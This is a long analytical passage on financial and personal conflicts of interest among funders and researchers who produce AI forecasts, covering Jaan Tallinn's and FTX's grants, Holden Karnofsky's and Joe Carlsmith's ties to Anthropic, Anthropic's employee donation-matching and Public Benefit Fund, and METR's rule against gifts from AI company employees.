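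The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Only the 2024 grant could have paid for work on it, because the much larger grant came after the scenario had attracted wide attention. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027* and contributes to the project's blog, was one of the recommenders in 2024. He belonged to the main group of recommenders, which supplied $71,000 of the $505,000, while the group focused on freedom supplied about 70%. Even if Alexander did not recuse himself, he could have directed only a small part of the grant.

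METR received less, and most of its 2025 award depended on other donors. It had until the end of September 2026 to raise $428,000 from them, which Tallinn would match. METR's ban on donations from developers' employees doesn't cover his money, because investors and outside directors are not employees.

The size of a group's grant doesn't show how much the recommenders valued giving it more money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) used the same software to estimate where another $15 million would go. METR would have received $1.21 million of it, more than any other applicant, and the AI Futures Project $220,000. The recommenders apparently thought the AI Futures Project already had most of the money it could use well, while METR could still use much more.

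### FTX's Anthropic shares and forecasting prizes

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, followed a policy similar to Tallinn's on a larger scale. He was closely associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money, and he funded several projects to reduce the risks of AI. In 2022 FTX bought $500 million of Anthropic shares. The shares carried no votes, so FTX had no formal control over Anthropic, but it would gain if the company's value rose.

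Meanwhile, FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, was paying for work on AI forecasts. In September 2022 it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed its own estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Entrants could argue for higher or lower probabilities, but to win one of the largest prizes they had to change the minds of people whose employer's fortune was partly invested in Anthropic.

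The prizes linked an investor to a forecast more directly than most of the grants Tallinn makes through his fund. Tallinn's recommenders decide which groups to support, and the groups write their own forecasts. The Future Fund published its current estimates, paid for challenges to them, and planned to use the results in its grantmaking. FTX's stake gave it an interest in what people believed about AI, although the prizes rewarded moving the estimates in either direction.

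FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, while the contest was still open. The Future Fund's staff had already resigned, and groups with approved but unpaid grants had to look for other donors. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest on similar questions in 2023.

FTX's Anthropic shares were one of its better assets. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that a sale of shares in 2024 raised $884 million, which went towards repaying customers. A further sale that year brought the total to about $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid. The shares would have been worth many times as much at Anthropic's listing, but the estate needed cash to pay its creditors.

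### Depending on one donor's assets

The Future Fund's grantees lost their funding even though the Anthropic shares had gained value. Their grants depended on FTX staying solvent, and FTX owned the shares when it failed, so its creditors had first claim on them. Bankman-Fried's plans for the profits made no difference because he had not given the shares to a charity.

Moskovitz and Tuna have given their Anthropic shares to their foundation, so a later collapse of their personal finances would probably not affect those shares. Tallinn's promise to spend his proceeds on safety is legally weaker. Unless he also donates his shares, he can change his mind, and his creditors would come before his grantees if he became insolvent. He has made his intentions easier to check than Bankman-Fried did. *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge* sets out a specific giving commitment for 2020 to 2024, and he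 published an overview of his donations for each of those years.

His giving also continued through the crash in cryptocurrency prices that preceded FTX's failure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists totals that add up to about $19.4 million for 2021, $18.1 million for 2022 and $42.3 million for 2023. The 2023 figure includes $9.6 million of his money in grants organised by another programme. Like Bankman-Fried, Tallinn held much of his wealth in cryptocurrency, but he did not run an exchange that owed its customers billions of dollars.

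A forecasting group that has already received a grant can keep working if the donor's shares lose half their value, although its next grant may be smaller. If the donor goes bankrupt, however, a court may order the group to return money it received shortly beforehand. Holding reserves can protect a group against a smaller grant, but it may have to use those reserves to return a bankrupt donor's money.

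The collapse of FTX also left fewer large donors interested in AI risk. Groups that had lost FTX's support could turn to Tallinn or to Moskovitz and Tuna, all of whom had invested in Anthropic, so losing one Anthropic investor made the field more dependent on the others. The matching pledges that Tallinn's fund introduced in 2025 partly address this problem. The fund says it wants to encourage other donors and make its grantees more independent, and METR could not collect most of its 2025 award without finding other donors.

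## Marriage, board seats and moves between employers

For more than ten years, Holden Karnofsky helped Moskovitz and Tuna decide how to give their money away. He is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, and has worked there since January 2025. These ties predate Anthropic. In a comment on Karnofsky's *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), Moskovitz thanked Amodei for luring Karnofsky to San Francisco about fourteen years earlier for his first meeting with Moskovitz and Tuna.

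Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy. When he left, Open Philanthropy credited him with training a generation of its leaders and with leading it to give much more weight to global catastrophic risks, which include risks from AI. His influence on its grants probably continued after he left.

| Period | Role at Open Philanthropy | Tie to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2021 | Executive director, later co-chief executive | Director of OpenAI |
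| 2021 to July 2023 | Co-chief executive, on leave towards the end | Married to Anthropic's president |
| July 2023 to April 2024 | Director of AI Strategy and board member | Married to Anthropic's president |
| From April 2024 | Board member only, until May 2025 at the latest | Married to Anthropic's president; Anthropic employee from January 2025 |

Karnofsky is no longer on either of the funder's two main boards. When he gave up his job in April 2024, he planned to remain a director "at least for the time being". By May 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Governance* did not list him on either board, and he is not on Coefficient Giving's more recent list. Neither he nor the organisation appears to have announced when or why he left. He could have been both an Anthropic employee and a director of the funder for about four months at most.

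Karnofsky's earlier roles overlapped for longer with his wife's work at Anthropic. Open Philanthropy made its core grant to Metaculus in the summer of 2022, when he was co-chief executive and she was running Anthropic with her brother Dario. The other chief executive, Alexander Berger, led the work on global health, so grants related to AI were probably Karnofsky's responsibility. Karnofsky (2023) announced in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* that he would stop running the organisation and work only on AI.

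### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit just over a year old, paid at $10 million a year for three years. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its work on safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy (2017) justified the grant more by this partnership than by how OpenAI would use the money. It wanted a close relationship with an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, did leading research and employed top researchers. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and on future policy problems.

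The grant was much larger than Open Philanthropy's others in the field, partly because of its view of AI timelines. Open Philanthropy thought that work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would probably be extremely important in that case. This judgement about timelines helped to create a tie between funder and developer, whereas critics of such ties usually worry that they will influence forecasts.

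The write-up ended by disclosing that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Earlier in the write-up, Open Philanthropy said it had relied largely on its technical advisers to identify OpenAI and DeepMind as the two most suitable organisations, but it did not specify which advisers.

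The choice of OpenAI and DeepMind was reasonable, and both became leading developers. But the process was weak because some of the people best placed to assess OpenAI had a conflict of interest. The write-up does not specify whether Karnofsky recused himself from any part of the decision.

Open Philanthropy received a board seat but no shares. The family gained a financial interest later, when Daniela Amodei joined OpenAI and acquired equity. Her husband sat on OpenAI's board while she worked there. She left in late 2020, and he left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because she had helped to launch Anthropic.

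Karnofsky stayed on as co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, although his wife's new job created a conflict there too. Unlike OpenAI, Open Philanthropy does not compete directly with Anthropic, but a grantmaker that pays for AI policy work and forecasts can also affect a developer's prospects.

Five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationship disclosures by default and removed most of the old ones from its website. It kept a few that others had already discussed publicly or that readers needed in order to understand a grant. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives the privacy of staff and grantees as one reason for the change. The public can therefore see the relationships connected to the OpenAI grant, but generally not those connected to later grants to forecasting groups.

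### How Karnofsky describes his conflict

At the listing price, each Anthropic founder's holding was worth about $20 billion, so Karnofsky's household probably has a larger stake in the company than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation does. He has written that his wife pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity and none of her OpenAI equity to charity, and that the pledge is not legally binding. The other 20% of her Anthropic shares would be worth about $4 billion.

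When Karnofsky announced his move to the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, a reader guessed that he might be among the ten people with the most to lose from a pause in AI development. The reader asked whether the couple would sell the shares. Karnofsky replied that his wife had no immediate plan to sell or donate all of them, and that the decision was hers. The shares carried important voting rights, so selling or donating them could affect how Anthropic was governed.

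He added that selling would make little difference, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president. That is a good argument about how others see him, but a less convincing one about his incentives. Without the shares, he would still care about his wife's company, but a pause would no longer cost the couple billions of dollars.

In another exchange, Karnofsky apologised for seeming to dismiss the conflict and said he had not meant to suggest that it wasn't affecting his views. He objected to people deducing his position on a particular question from his marriage, which he said had led them to wrong conclusions more than once. He also said that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that almost everything he advocates would reduce the value of the equity if it had any effect.

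That last claim depends on the alternative to voluntary commitments. Karnofsky wrote about such commitments at Carnegie, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. The policy sets out how Anthropic will manage the dangers of increasingly capable models. Such a commitment burdens a company more than having no rules, but probably less than a strict law or a compulsory pause. Mathews and Goldman found that Karnofsky is now an Anthropic employee who works on the policy and reports to the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.

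### Recusal at the funder

Coefficient Giving does not automatically recuse staff who have a close relationship with someone at a possible grantee. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relevant relationships and financial interests and update it at least once a year. The list covers relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, among others. The legal team then recommends a remedy, such as having the investigator disclose the conflict to the people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or removing the investigator from the case.

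Staff may own shares in individual companies, but they may not trade shares of companies on a restricted list or use confidential information to trade. The policy also discourages them from joining grantees' boards, because a director's duty of loyalty can conflict with a grantmaker's job. Open Philanthropy sought a seat on OpenAI's board in 2017.

The public summary applies to "team members" and has no separate rule for the organisation's directors. That gap matters less for Karnofsky now that he has left, but Moskovitz and Tuna still hold half the seats on each board. They could recuse themselves from a single grant, but staying out of every decision that might affect Anthropic would be much harder, since AI is one of the largest subjects they fund.

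Karnofsky was co-chief executive before the current version of the policy. Open Philanthropy's rules at the time required decision-makers to consider relationships before approving a grant, but there is no public account of how it handled his marriage when making grants to forecasters.

### Anthropic's board and trust

Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy employee, was a director of Anthropic until May 2024. Anthropic said he stepped down to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. He said elsewhere that the seat conflicted with his employer's policy advocacy. As a director he had a legal duty to Anthropic, while Open Philanthropy supported work on AI regulation that could have gone against the company's commercial interests. By 2026, none of the seven directors Anthropic listed worked for the funder.

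Other links involve the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created so that people without a financial interest in the company would choose some of its directors. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint a growing number of directors, and in 2026 its appointees became a majority of the board. Anthropic's board selected the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

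Three of those five had close links to the network of funders. Zach Robinson, then interim head of Effective Ventures US, had been Open Philanthropy's chief of staff. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, had been a managing director at GiveWell. Paul Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team testing AI models. METR became independent around the end of 2023, so for a few months Christiano was both a trustee of Anthropic and the head of METR's parent organisation.

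The other two ran organizations that depend on donors. Kanika Bahl led Evidence Action, a global health charity, and Jason Matheny led the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had received Open Philanthropy grants for work on AI policy. Matheny resigned in December 2023 to avoid a conflict with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

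Bahl and Robinson have since left too. According to Anthropic, the newer trustees include Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. Anthropic also announced the appointment of Tino Cuéllar, who was president of Carnegie when Karnofsky worked there.

Trustees don't gain when Anthropic's shares rise, so their conflict of interest is weaker than an ordinary shareholder's. But they have a responsibility towards the company and may learn things about it that they cannot publish. Christiano's overlap was the most important for forecasting, and it was short.

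### Divesh Makan and ICONIQ

Divesh Makan was on the board of Open Philanthropy's research nonprofit while ICONIQ, the investment firm where he is a partner, was buying a stake in Anthropic. ICONIQ manages money for wealthy families and also runs venture funds. According to Fortune (2024), Makan became known for managing the fortunes of Facebook's founders, including Moskovitz.

Anthropic named ICONIQ, Makan's firm, as the lead investor in its September 2025 round. Open Philanthropy still listed Makan as a director that November. ICONIQ invested again in the May 2026 round, as it announced in *Tripling Down on Anthropic*. By then Makan had left the board of the nonprofit, which listed Rakesh Mehta as a director in his place.

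Makan had already been a director for a long time when ICONIQ led that round. LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, has kept an old list of the nonprofit's board that includes both him and Karnofsky. The nonprofit employs most of the funder's researchers, who would ordinarily include those writing the funder's own AI forecasts. Nothing on record suggests that Makan took part in those forecasts, but as a director he shared responsibility for the nonprofit that produced them.

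ICONIQ's work for Moskovitz also raises a question about his statement that he gets "no personal benefit" from Anthropic, because a client of the firm could own Anthropic shares indirectly through a fund. Most of the firm's clients keep their investments private, and it is not publicly known whether Moskovitz has money in such a fund.

### Joe Carlsmith

Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and eventually led its Worldview Investigations team, which examined the beliefs about AI that Open Philanthropy's grants depended on. Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* sums up the team's hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad."

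Three of the team's reports dealt with when advanced AI would arrive. Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power training transformative AI would take, using brains and evolution as comparisons. Carlsmith estimated how much computation a human brain performs. Tom Davidson asked what one could predict from little more than the history of AI research and similar projects. Other reports covered the speed of progress and its effects on economic growth, so the funder was producing AI forecasts itself as well as paying for them.

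In November 2025 Carlsmith moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models and the written principles that describe it. He accepted equity in the company, and before joining he already owned shares in listed companies whose value depends on AI.

His decision led to a public argument about whether people in such jobs should own their employer's shares. One critic argued that someone who evaluates a model's character should not stand to lose a fortune if the evaluation shows that the company ought to stop. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He said it could bias his judgement, and that even without bias, what is best for a shareholder might not be best for the world.

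He nevertheless decided to take the equity for now. He could donate some of it, and he wanted financial security, freedom to choose his future work and the means to help his family. Refusing it would not remove every conflict of interest, since he would still depend on his salary. He planned to reconsider once he understood his role better, and to sell or give up the shares if he decided he should.

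Another Anthropic employee replied that friends, colleagues and status distort people's thinking far more than shares do. He said he did not notice his equity affecting him when he argued for things that would cost the company money. A critic answered that people are often unaware of what influences them, which is a strong reason not to rely on self-reports like his. But the employee's point about social influence also applies to forecasters who own no shares and spend most of their time with developers' employees.

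The debate also included a case for keeping the shares. An employee who asks the company to slow down may persuade colleagues more easily if they know he would lose money too. This advantage mostly applies inside the company, because outsiders find it hard to judge what is in a company's interest. Some outsiders already dismiss warnings about extinction as advertising.

### Ajeya Cotra

Cotra, who wrote the report on computing power, later led grantmaking on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, which depends on two Anthropic investors. In January 2026 she moved to METR, which lists her among its technical staff and refuses donations from developers' employees.

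Cotra is married to Christiano, which links her household to OpenAI through his former job and to Anthropic through his time as a trustee. The trust's rules barred him from having any financial interest in Anthropic while he served, but did not cover OpenAI equity. Cotra does not appear to have said publicly whether she owns, or has given up, shares in any developer.

The move itself gave her no stake in a developer. Her friendships and her experience as a funder could still affect METR's work, and METR also gained someone who had spent years forecasting AI progress. METR's promise to disclose conflicts covers its assessments of individual companies, but its time-horizon measurements influence forecasts of the whole industry, where a conflict with one company is harder to isolate.

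### Daniel Kokotajlo

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as its models approached human abilities. He refused to sign its exit agreement, which included a promise not to criticise the company, although he risked losing equity he had already earned. That equity, which he valued at about $1.7 million, made up most of his family's wealth.

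In May 2024, after press reports about these agreements, OpenAI said it would not cancel former employees' vested equity and released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo had been prepared to lose his equity, but OpenAI withdrew the threat. Some accounts say, less accurately, that he gave it up.

His refusal is good evidence that he would sacrifice a large sum to speak freely, but it did not end his financial interest in OpenAI. Unless he has since sold his equity, he would still gain if the company did well, and would probably lose if governments adopted the restrictions on AI development that he supports.

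### Current interests and current roles

These cases differ both in what the person has at stake and in whether that person still has a say over forecasts.

| Person | Interest in a developer | Part in forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Current: Anthropic job and wife's shares | Past: ran and helped govern the funder |
| Joe Carlsmith | Current: Anthropic job and equity | Past: wrote forecasts and led the team |
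| Divesh Makan | Current: his firm's Anthropic investment | Past: director of the research nonprofit |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Past: director of Anthropic | Worked for the funder |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Current only if he has kept his OpenAI equity | Current: leads the AI Futures Project |
| Ajeya Cotra | None known; husband's past roles | Current: works at METR |
| Tino Cuéllar | Trustee without a financial interest | None; an acquaintance of Karnofsky |

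The three people with the clearest financial interests no longer have a formal role at the funder. Their interests and roles overlapped most between 2021 and 2025, so these ties are more relevant to grants and forecasts from those years than to new ones. Kokotajlo is the main exception, because he may still have equity and continues to publish.

People who once had a financial interest in a company may keep habits and loyalties from that time, but they no longer lose money when a forecast hurts the company. An acquaintance is even weaker evidence of a conflict. AI safety is a small field, and many of its leading people have worked, studied or lived together. If every friendship counted as a conflict, almost everyone who knows enough to forecast AI progress would have one.

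### The case for inside knowledge

Developers see their models months before the public does. Their employees know how much AI speeds up the company's research, which experiments have failed and how much computing power it expects to have. Forecasters who expect AI to accelerate AI research need this kind of information, and people who have worked at a developer understand it better than those who have only read about it.

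Open Philanthropy justified its 2017 partnership with OpenAI by saying it expected the partnership to improve its understanding of AI research. Carlsmith gave a similar reason for joining Anthropic, since he had been writing about frontier AI development from a distance for years.

The benefit to the public depends on the direction of the move. Kokotajlo left a developer and used his experience there in published scenarios. Karnofsky and Carlsmith joined one, where much of what they learn is confidential. Carlsmith needs Anthropic's approval to publish about his work there. He may write freely about other AI topics if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he informally updates the communications staff on his plans. He could therefore publish a timeline forecast, but not any confidential evidence behind it.

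Inside knowledge also goes out of date. Kokotajlo's was about a year old when *AI 2027* appeared and more than two and a half years old by the end of 2026. Forecasters can get newer information without taking a salary or shares from a developer. METR tests models that the companies let it use, and FRI surveys AI companies' employees, though neither method gives them everything an employee knows.

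Carlsmith set out many of his views before he joined Anthropic, including his belief that AI has at least a one in ten chance of destroying humanity's future. He also declined to promise that his opinions would not move closer to those of his new colleagues. If they do, readers can see the change by comparing his old and new writing, but will find it hard to tell whether he changed his mind because of what he learned or where he worked.

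## Donations from Anthropic's founders and employees

Joe Carlsmith is one of many Anthropic employees who may give some of their shares to charity. The seven founders have promised to donate most of theirs. About half the staff take part in a programme in which the company adds its own shares to their gifts, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge Contrasts With Elon Musk's SpaceX Stock Price* (2026). Because these donors work at Anthropic, their gifts would tie a forecasting group to the company more closely than gifts from Moskovitz and Tuna, who only invested in it.

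### The founders' pledge

WFTV reported that the founders have pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity, and that the pledged shares are worth $112 billion at the listing price of $83 each. That figure is consistent with Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder at the end of September 2026, including some stock options. The seven founders together held about 1.7 billion shares, worth $141 billion at $83 each, and 80% of that is $113 billion.

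Anthropic has several classes of stock. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry a vote and a claim on the company's value. Class N shares, some of which Google and Amazon hold, carry the same claim but no vote. Dividing the founders' shares by Class A alone would therefore exaggerate their stake in the company. The founders own only about 9% of the company, but they also control a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

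The pledges are voluntary and the founders can withdraw them, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. The historian of philanthropy Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to "empty the safe", although he expects donors from AI companies to feel more urgency than earlier donors did. The founders also do not have to give to AI causes. The US Treasury secretary said after the listing that at least one of them would soon donate to a government savings programme for children.

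### How the company matches a gift

Anthropic adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee donates, and one for each share from a newer employee. If an engineer who joined early pledges 10,000 shares, worth $830,000 at the listing price, the company adds 30,000 Class N shares, and charity receives 40,000 shares worth $3.32 million. If a newer colleague pledges the same number, charity receives 20,000 shares worth $1.66 million.

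Because the number of shares is fixed, the value of the gift depends on the share price. If the price fell to $50 before the transfer, the engineer's matched gift would be worth $2 million. If she can choose where both her own shares and the matching shares go, she directs four dollars for every dollar she gives up. Anthropic's other shareholders bear the cost of the match, because the extra shares dilute their holdings.

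A pledge may also give an employee some power within the company. Anthropic gives employees Class E shares, which have no financial value but carry votes on certain special matters. According to thezvi, employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The founders can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust with the employees' votes.

UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* gives two figures for the programme, both from TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic disclosed in the S-1 that it had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026. TechCrunch estimated the pledges at about $23 billion, apparently using a price of about $95 a share, which implies about 240 million shares. The table values both sets of shares at the listing price and adds the founders' pledge and the company's new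 Public Benefit Fund. The percentages assume about 17 billion total shares before the listing, since the fund's 850 million shares were 5% of the total.

| Source | Shares | Value at $83 | Share of the company before the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 1,361 million | $113bn | 8% |
| Public Benefit Fund | 850 million | $71bn | 5% |
| Company match | 550 million | $46bn | 3.2% |
| Employees' pledges | 240 million | $20bn | 1.4% |
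| Total | about 3,000 million | $249bn | about 18% |

Anthropic puts the total at roughly 20%. Rounding may explain the difference, or the company may count shares that employees have already donated.

The reserve is about 2.3 times TechCrunch's estimate of the pledges. If that estimate is right, about two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the higher matching rate, so longer-serving employees will direct most of the money. The reserve is far too small to match the founders' whole pledge, even at one to one.

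Employees have pledged much more than outsiders once expected. When Anthropic was reportedly about to raise money at a valuation of $60 billion, a forum post, *akrolsmir's shortform*, estimated that employees would give about $90 million a year before matching, assuming that a fifth of them donated. Since then, the company's value has risen about 25-fold, and about half of its employees have joined the programme.

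### When the money can move

Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so large grants from them are unlikely before then. A few could give sooner, because the company let staff sell some stock in February 2026. But according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, would-be buyers were struggling to find employees who wanted to sell.

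Anthropic works with donor-advised fund providers such as Daffy. The engineer in the example could put her shares into such a fund, which could sell them and invest the money elsewhere while she decided what to support. Federal law sets a minimum annual payout for private foundations but not for these funds, so she might wait years to give the money away. Daffy's chief executive expects this younger generation of donors to give more quickly than earlier ones.

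Once the account has sold its Anthropic shares, a fall in the share price no longer affects how much it can give. The engineer may still have a financial conflict of interest, because she keeps her salary and any shares she didn't pledge. If she recommends a grant to Epoch AI, the public may never learn that an Anthropic employee paid for its work.

### The Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic announced its own fund with 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval. UA.News reported around the time of the listing that the fund had received nearly 850 million shares. The board may add another 2% of the company's shares each time the company's value rises by 50%. It could first do so at about $124.50 a share, 1.5 times the listing price.

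The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a tax-exempt charity. Anthropic chose this form so that it could give in more ways, including directly to groups of people. The fund also doesn't have a private foundation's payout or reporting duties. Anthropic controls the shares until the fund gives them or their proceeds away, whereas an employee who has put shares into a donor-advised fund can't take them back. The shares are Class N, so the fund can't vote with them.

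Anthropic's public benefit fund could pay for AI forecasts. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* quotes the company as saying that it "might explore large donations to traditional nonprofits", which could include Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund for lobbying and political donations, but not for research. It also said the fund might address AI's effect on workers, a subject Karger and colleagues asked their forecasters about.

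No public evidence shows that the fund has paid for a forecast. UA.News describes $200 million for studying AI's effects on workers as the fund's first commitment. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* describes it as an earlier promise by the company, and Anthropic's announcement supports that account.

A grant from the fund would be a more direct tie than a gift from an employee because the money would come from the company. Epoch AI already sells services to Anthropic, so a grant would add a new kind of funding to an existing relationship. A grant would be a bigger change for METR, which takes no money from AI companies. As of October, Anthropic had not explained how it would govern the fund. Unless Anthropic lets people outside the company choose the grants, a forecaster who applied would be asking it to pay for predictions about its own industry.

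### The forecast wave of donations

In September 2026, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving told Smith that new donors from AI companies might give about $40 billion a year. He said this would be comparable to four or five Gates Foundations but less than a tenth of all US philanthropy.

Berger took the figure from *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), an essay by Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff added the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, which she valued at about $220 billion, to the shares that Anthropic's founders and employees are likely to give. Her total was roughly $370 billion, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. If the donors gave a tenth of that each year, it would come to $37 billion a year.

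Nearly 60% of Ransohoff's $37 billion total belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, so Anthropic's donors account for about $15 billion. At the listing price, the founders' and employees' pledges, together with the company match, are worth about $179 billion, which would yield nearly $18 billion a year at the same rate.

Either number could be far off. Large foundations often spend close to the legal minimum of 5% a year, and halving the rate would halve the estimate. One contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* thought 10% a year was plausible but noted that the total depends on the valuations of two volatile companies. Ransohoff calculated that annual giving could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors spent faster.

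A very small share of this money would be enough to replace all of AI forecasting's current funding. One-thousandth of $18 billion is $18 million, and Epoch AI's listed donations have averaged about $12 million a year. A few employees who cared about forecasting could match Coefficient Giving's support for Epoch AI.

Many donors will want help choosing where to give. Coefficient Giving invites people who plan to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, and Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Transformer names Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project as other advisers likely to receive employees' money. Transformer also has an interest in where this money goes. It discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and that Longview has given to its publisher.

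Berger said in July that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot but that he didn't expect it to dominate. If he is wrong, forecasting groups could gain hundreds of new donors and still depend on the same grantmakers for approval.

The expected donations may already be affecting other donors. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity group SecureBio, reasoned that a dollar given before they arrive should do more good than one given afterward. If other donors agree, they may give early and then leave later funding to Anthropic's employees. They may also shift their giving to groups that can't accept employees' gifts, which would help METR.

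### Whom employees might choose

Critics worry that Anthropic's donors will favour groups whose work suits the company, even if nobody asks them to. Transformer reported one forum commenter's prediction that they would hesitate to "bite the hand that feeds them". It also said that groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development, were unlikely to receive much of the money.

Thousands of donors, each deciding separately and sincerely, could still give one kind of forecaster more money than another. People who think Anthropic is dangerous mostly don't apply to work there, and those who join hear its arguments every day. Employees are therefore likely to consider an organisation that helps AI companies manage risks more useful than one that wants to stop those companies. They might also consider a forecasting group that shares their expectations about AI more useful than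 one that takes both sides seriously.

Some pressure may come from the groups themselves. The forum post *incoming money integrity and collective action problems* describes the risks that every charity will pitch to Anthropic's staff directly and that some will be less than honest to raise money. A forecaster might play down an unwelcome result before a donor has shown any preference. The head of one animal welfare charity told the Associated Press that he had met a couple of Anthropic employees, but knowing their philanthropic advisers might matter more.

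The main reply is that Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees disagree with one another about the company's policies and about charity. Effective altruism, the movement behind many of these groups, has a visible following among the employees, but its size is uncertain. According to Dagens PS, the Financial Times counted more than 60 current and former employees who had publicly pledged at least a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can, an organisation connected with the movement. That count equals about 1% of the present staff. Transformer wrote that the true number might be in the hundreds.

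The sums are so large that groups opposed to Anthropic's plans could grow even if they received a small share. Employees' pledges and the match come to about $66 billion at the listing price. If 1% of that went to such groups, they would receive $660 million, about thirteen times all of Epoch AI's listed donations since 2022.

This reply is persuasive about whether dissenting forecasters can survive, but less so about balance. Early employees have more influence than later ones because they usually own more shares and can get the higher match. They also joined when the company was smaller and its staff probably had more similar views. If they mostly agree about AI, differences of opinion among newer staff will have little effect on where the money goes.

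Grant records from 2027 onwards could help settle the question. If groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies grow much more slowly than similar groups that don't, the critics will have some support. They would still need to show that the donors' employment was the reason, since employees may just think those groups are less effective. Gifts through donor-advised funds will make the comparison difficult unless recipients name their donors.

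TNW raises the separate concern that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' market value. A crash in AI shares could shrink the budgets of groups that study AI just when the public most wanted to know what had gone wrong. Donors can reduce this risk by selling the shares soon after donating them and investing the proceeds elsewhere.

### METR's rule on employee gifts

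METR refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", and its donation page links its independence to having a wide range of donors. An Anthropic employee therefore can't donate to METR directly or recommend a grant to it from a donor-advised fund, since that grant would be made at the employee's direction.

It is less clear whether the rule covers donations made through pooled funds. METR accepts money from Longview's pooled funds, and the Astralis Foundation, another likely adviser to Anthropic's donors, also supports METR. If an employee gives to such a fund without mentioning METR and the fund's managers later choose METR, the employee has neither made nor directed a donation to METR, so the wording of the rule doesn't obviously forbid it. Employee money could reach METR this way, although there is no public evidence that it has.

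A fund could keep Anthropic employees' donations out of its grants to METR, but METR could still benefit from them indirectly. Suppose a fund has $10 million from Anthropic employees and $10 million from other donors, and wants to give METR $2 million. It could take the whole grant from the other donors' money and use the employees' money for other projects. Without the employees' money, though, the fund might have needed that $2 million for one of those projects.

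Giving through a pooled fund removes much of the donor's control. An employee who dislikes one of METR's findings can't cut off its grant, and METR may never learn who paid into the fund. But the employee can still stop giving to the fund, and its managers may want to keep a large donor happy. METR could remove most of this remaining influence by asking pooled funds to exclude money from frontier developers' employees from its grants and to confirm this each year.

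The rule as worded also doesn't cover former employees, who could still gain from Anthropic's success if they keep a large holding. It may miss more people after the spring of 2027, when more staff can afford to leave.

### The condition for outside reviewers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in February 2026, recommends that major AI companies commission independent organisations to review their safety claims. Transformer reports that these reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and suggests that the company may have in mind a nonprofit like METR. Such a reviewer may also publish measurements that forecasters use, as METR does with its time horizons.

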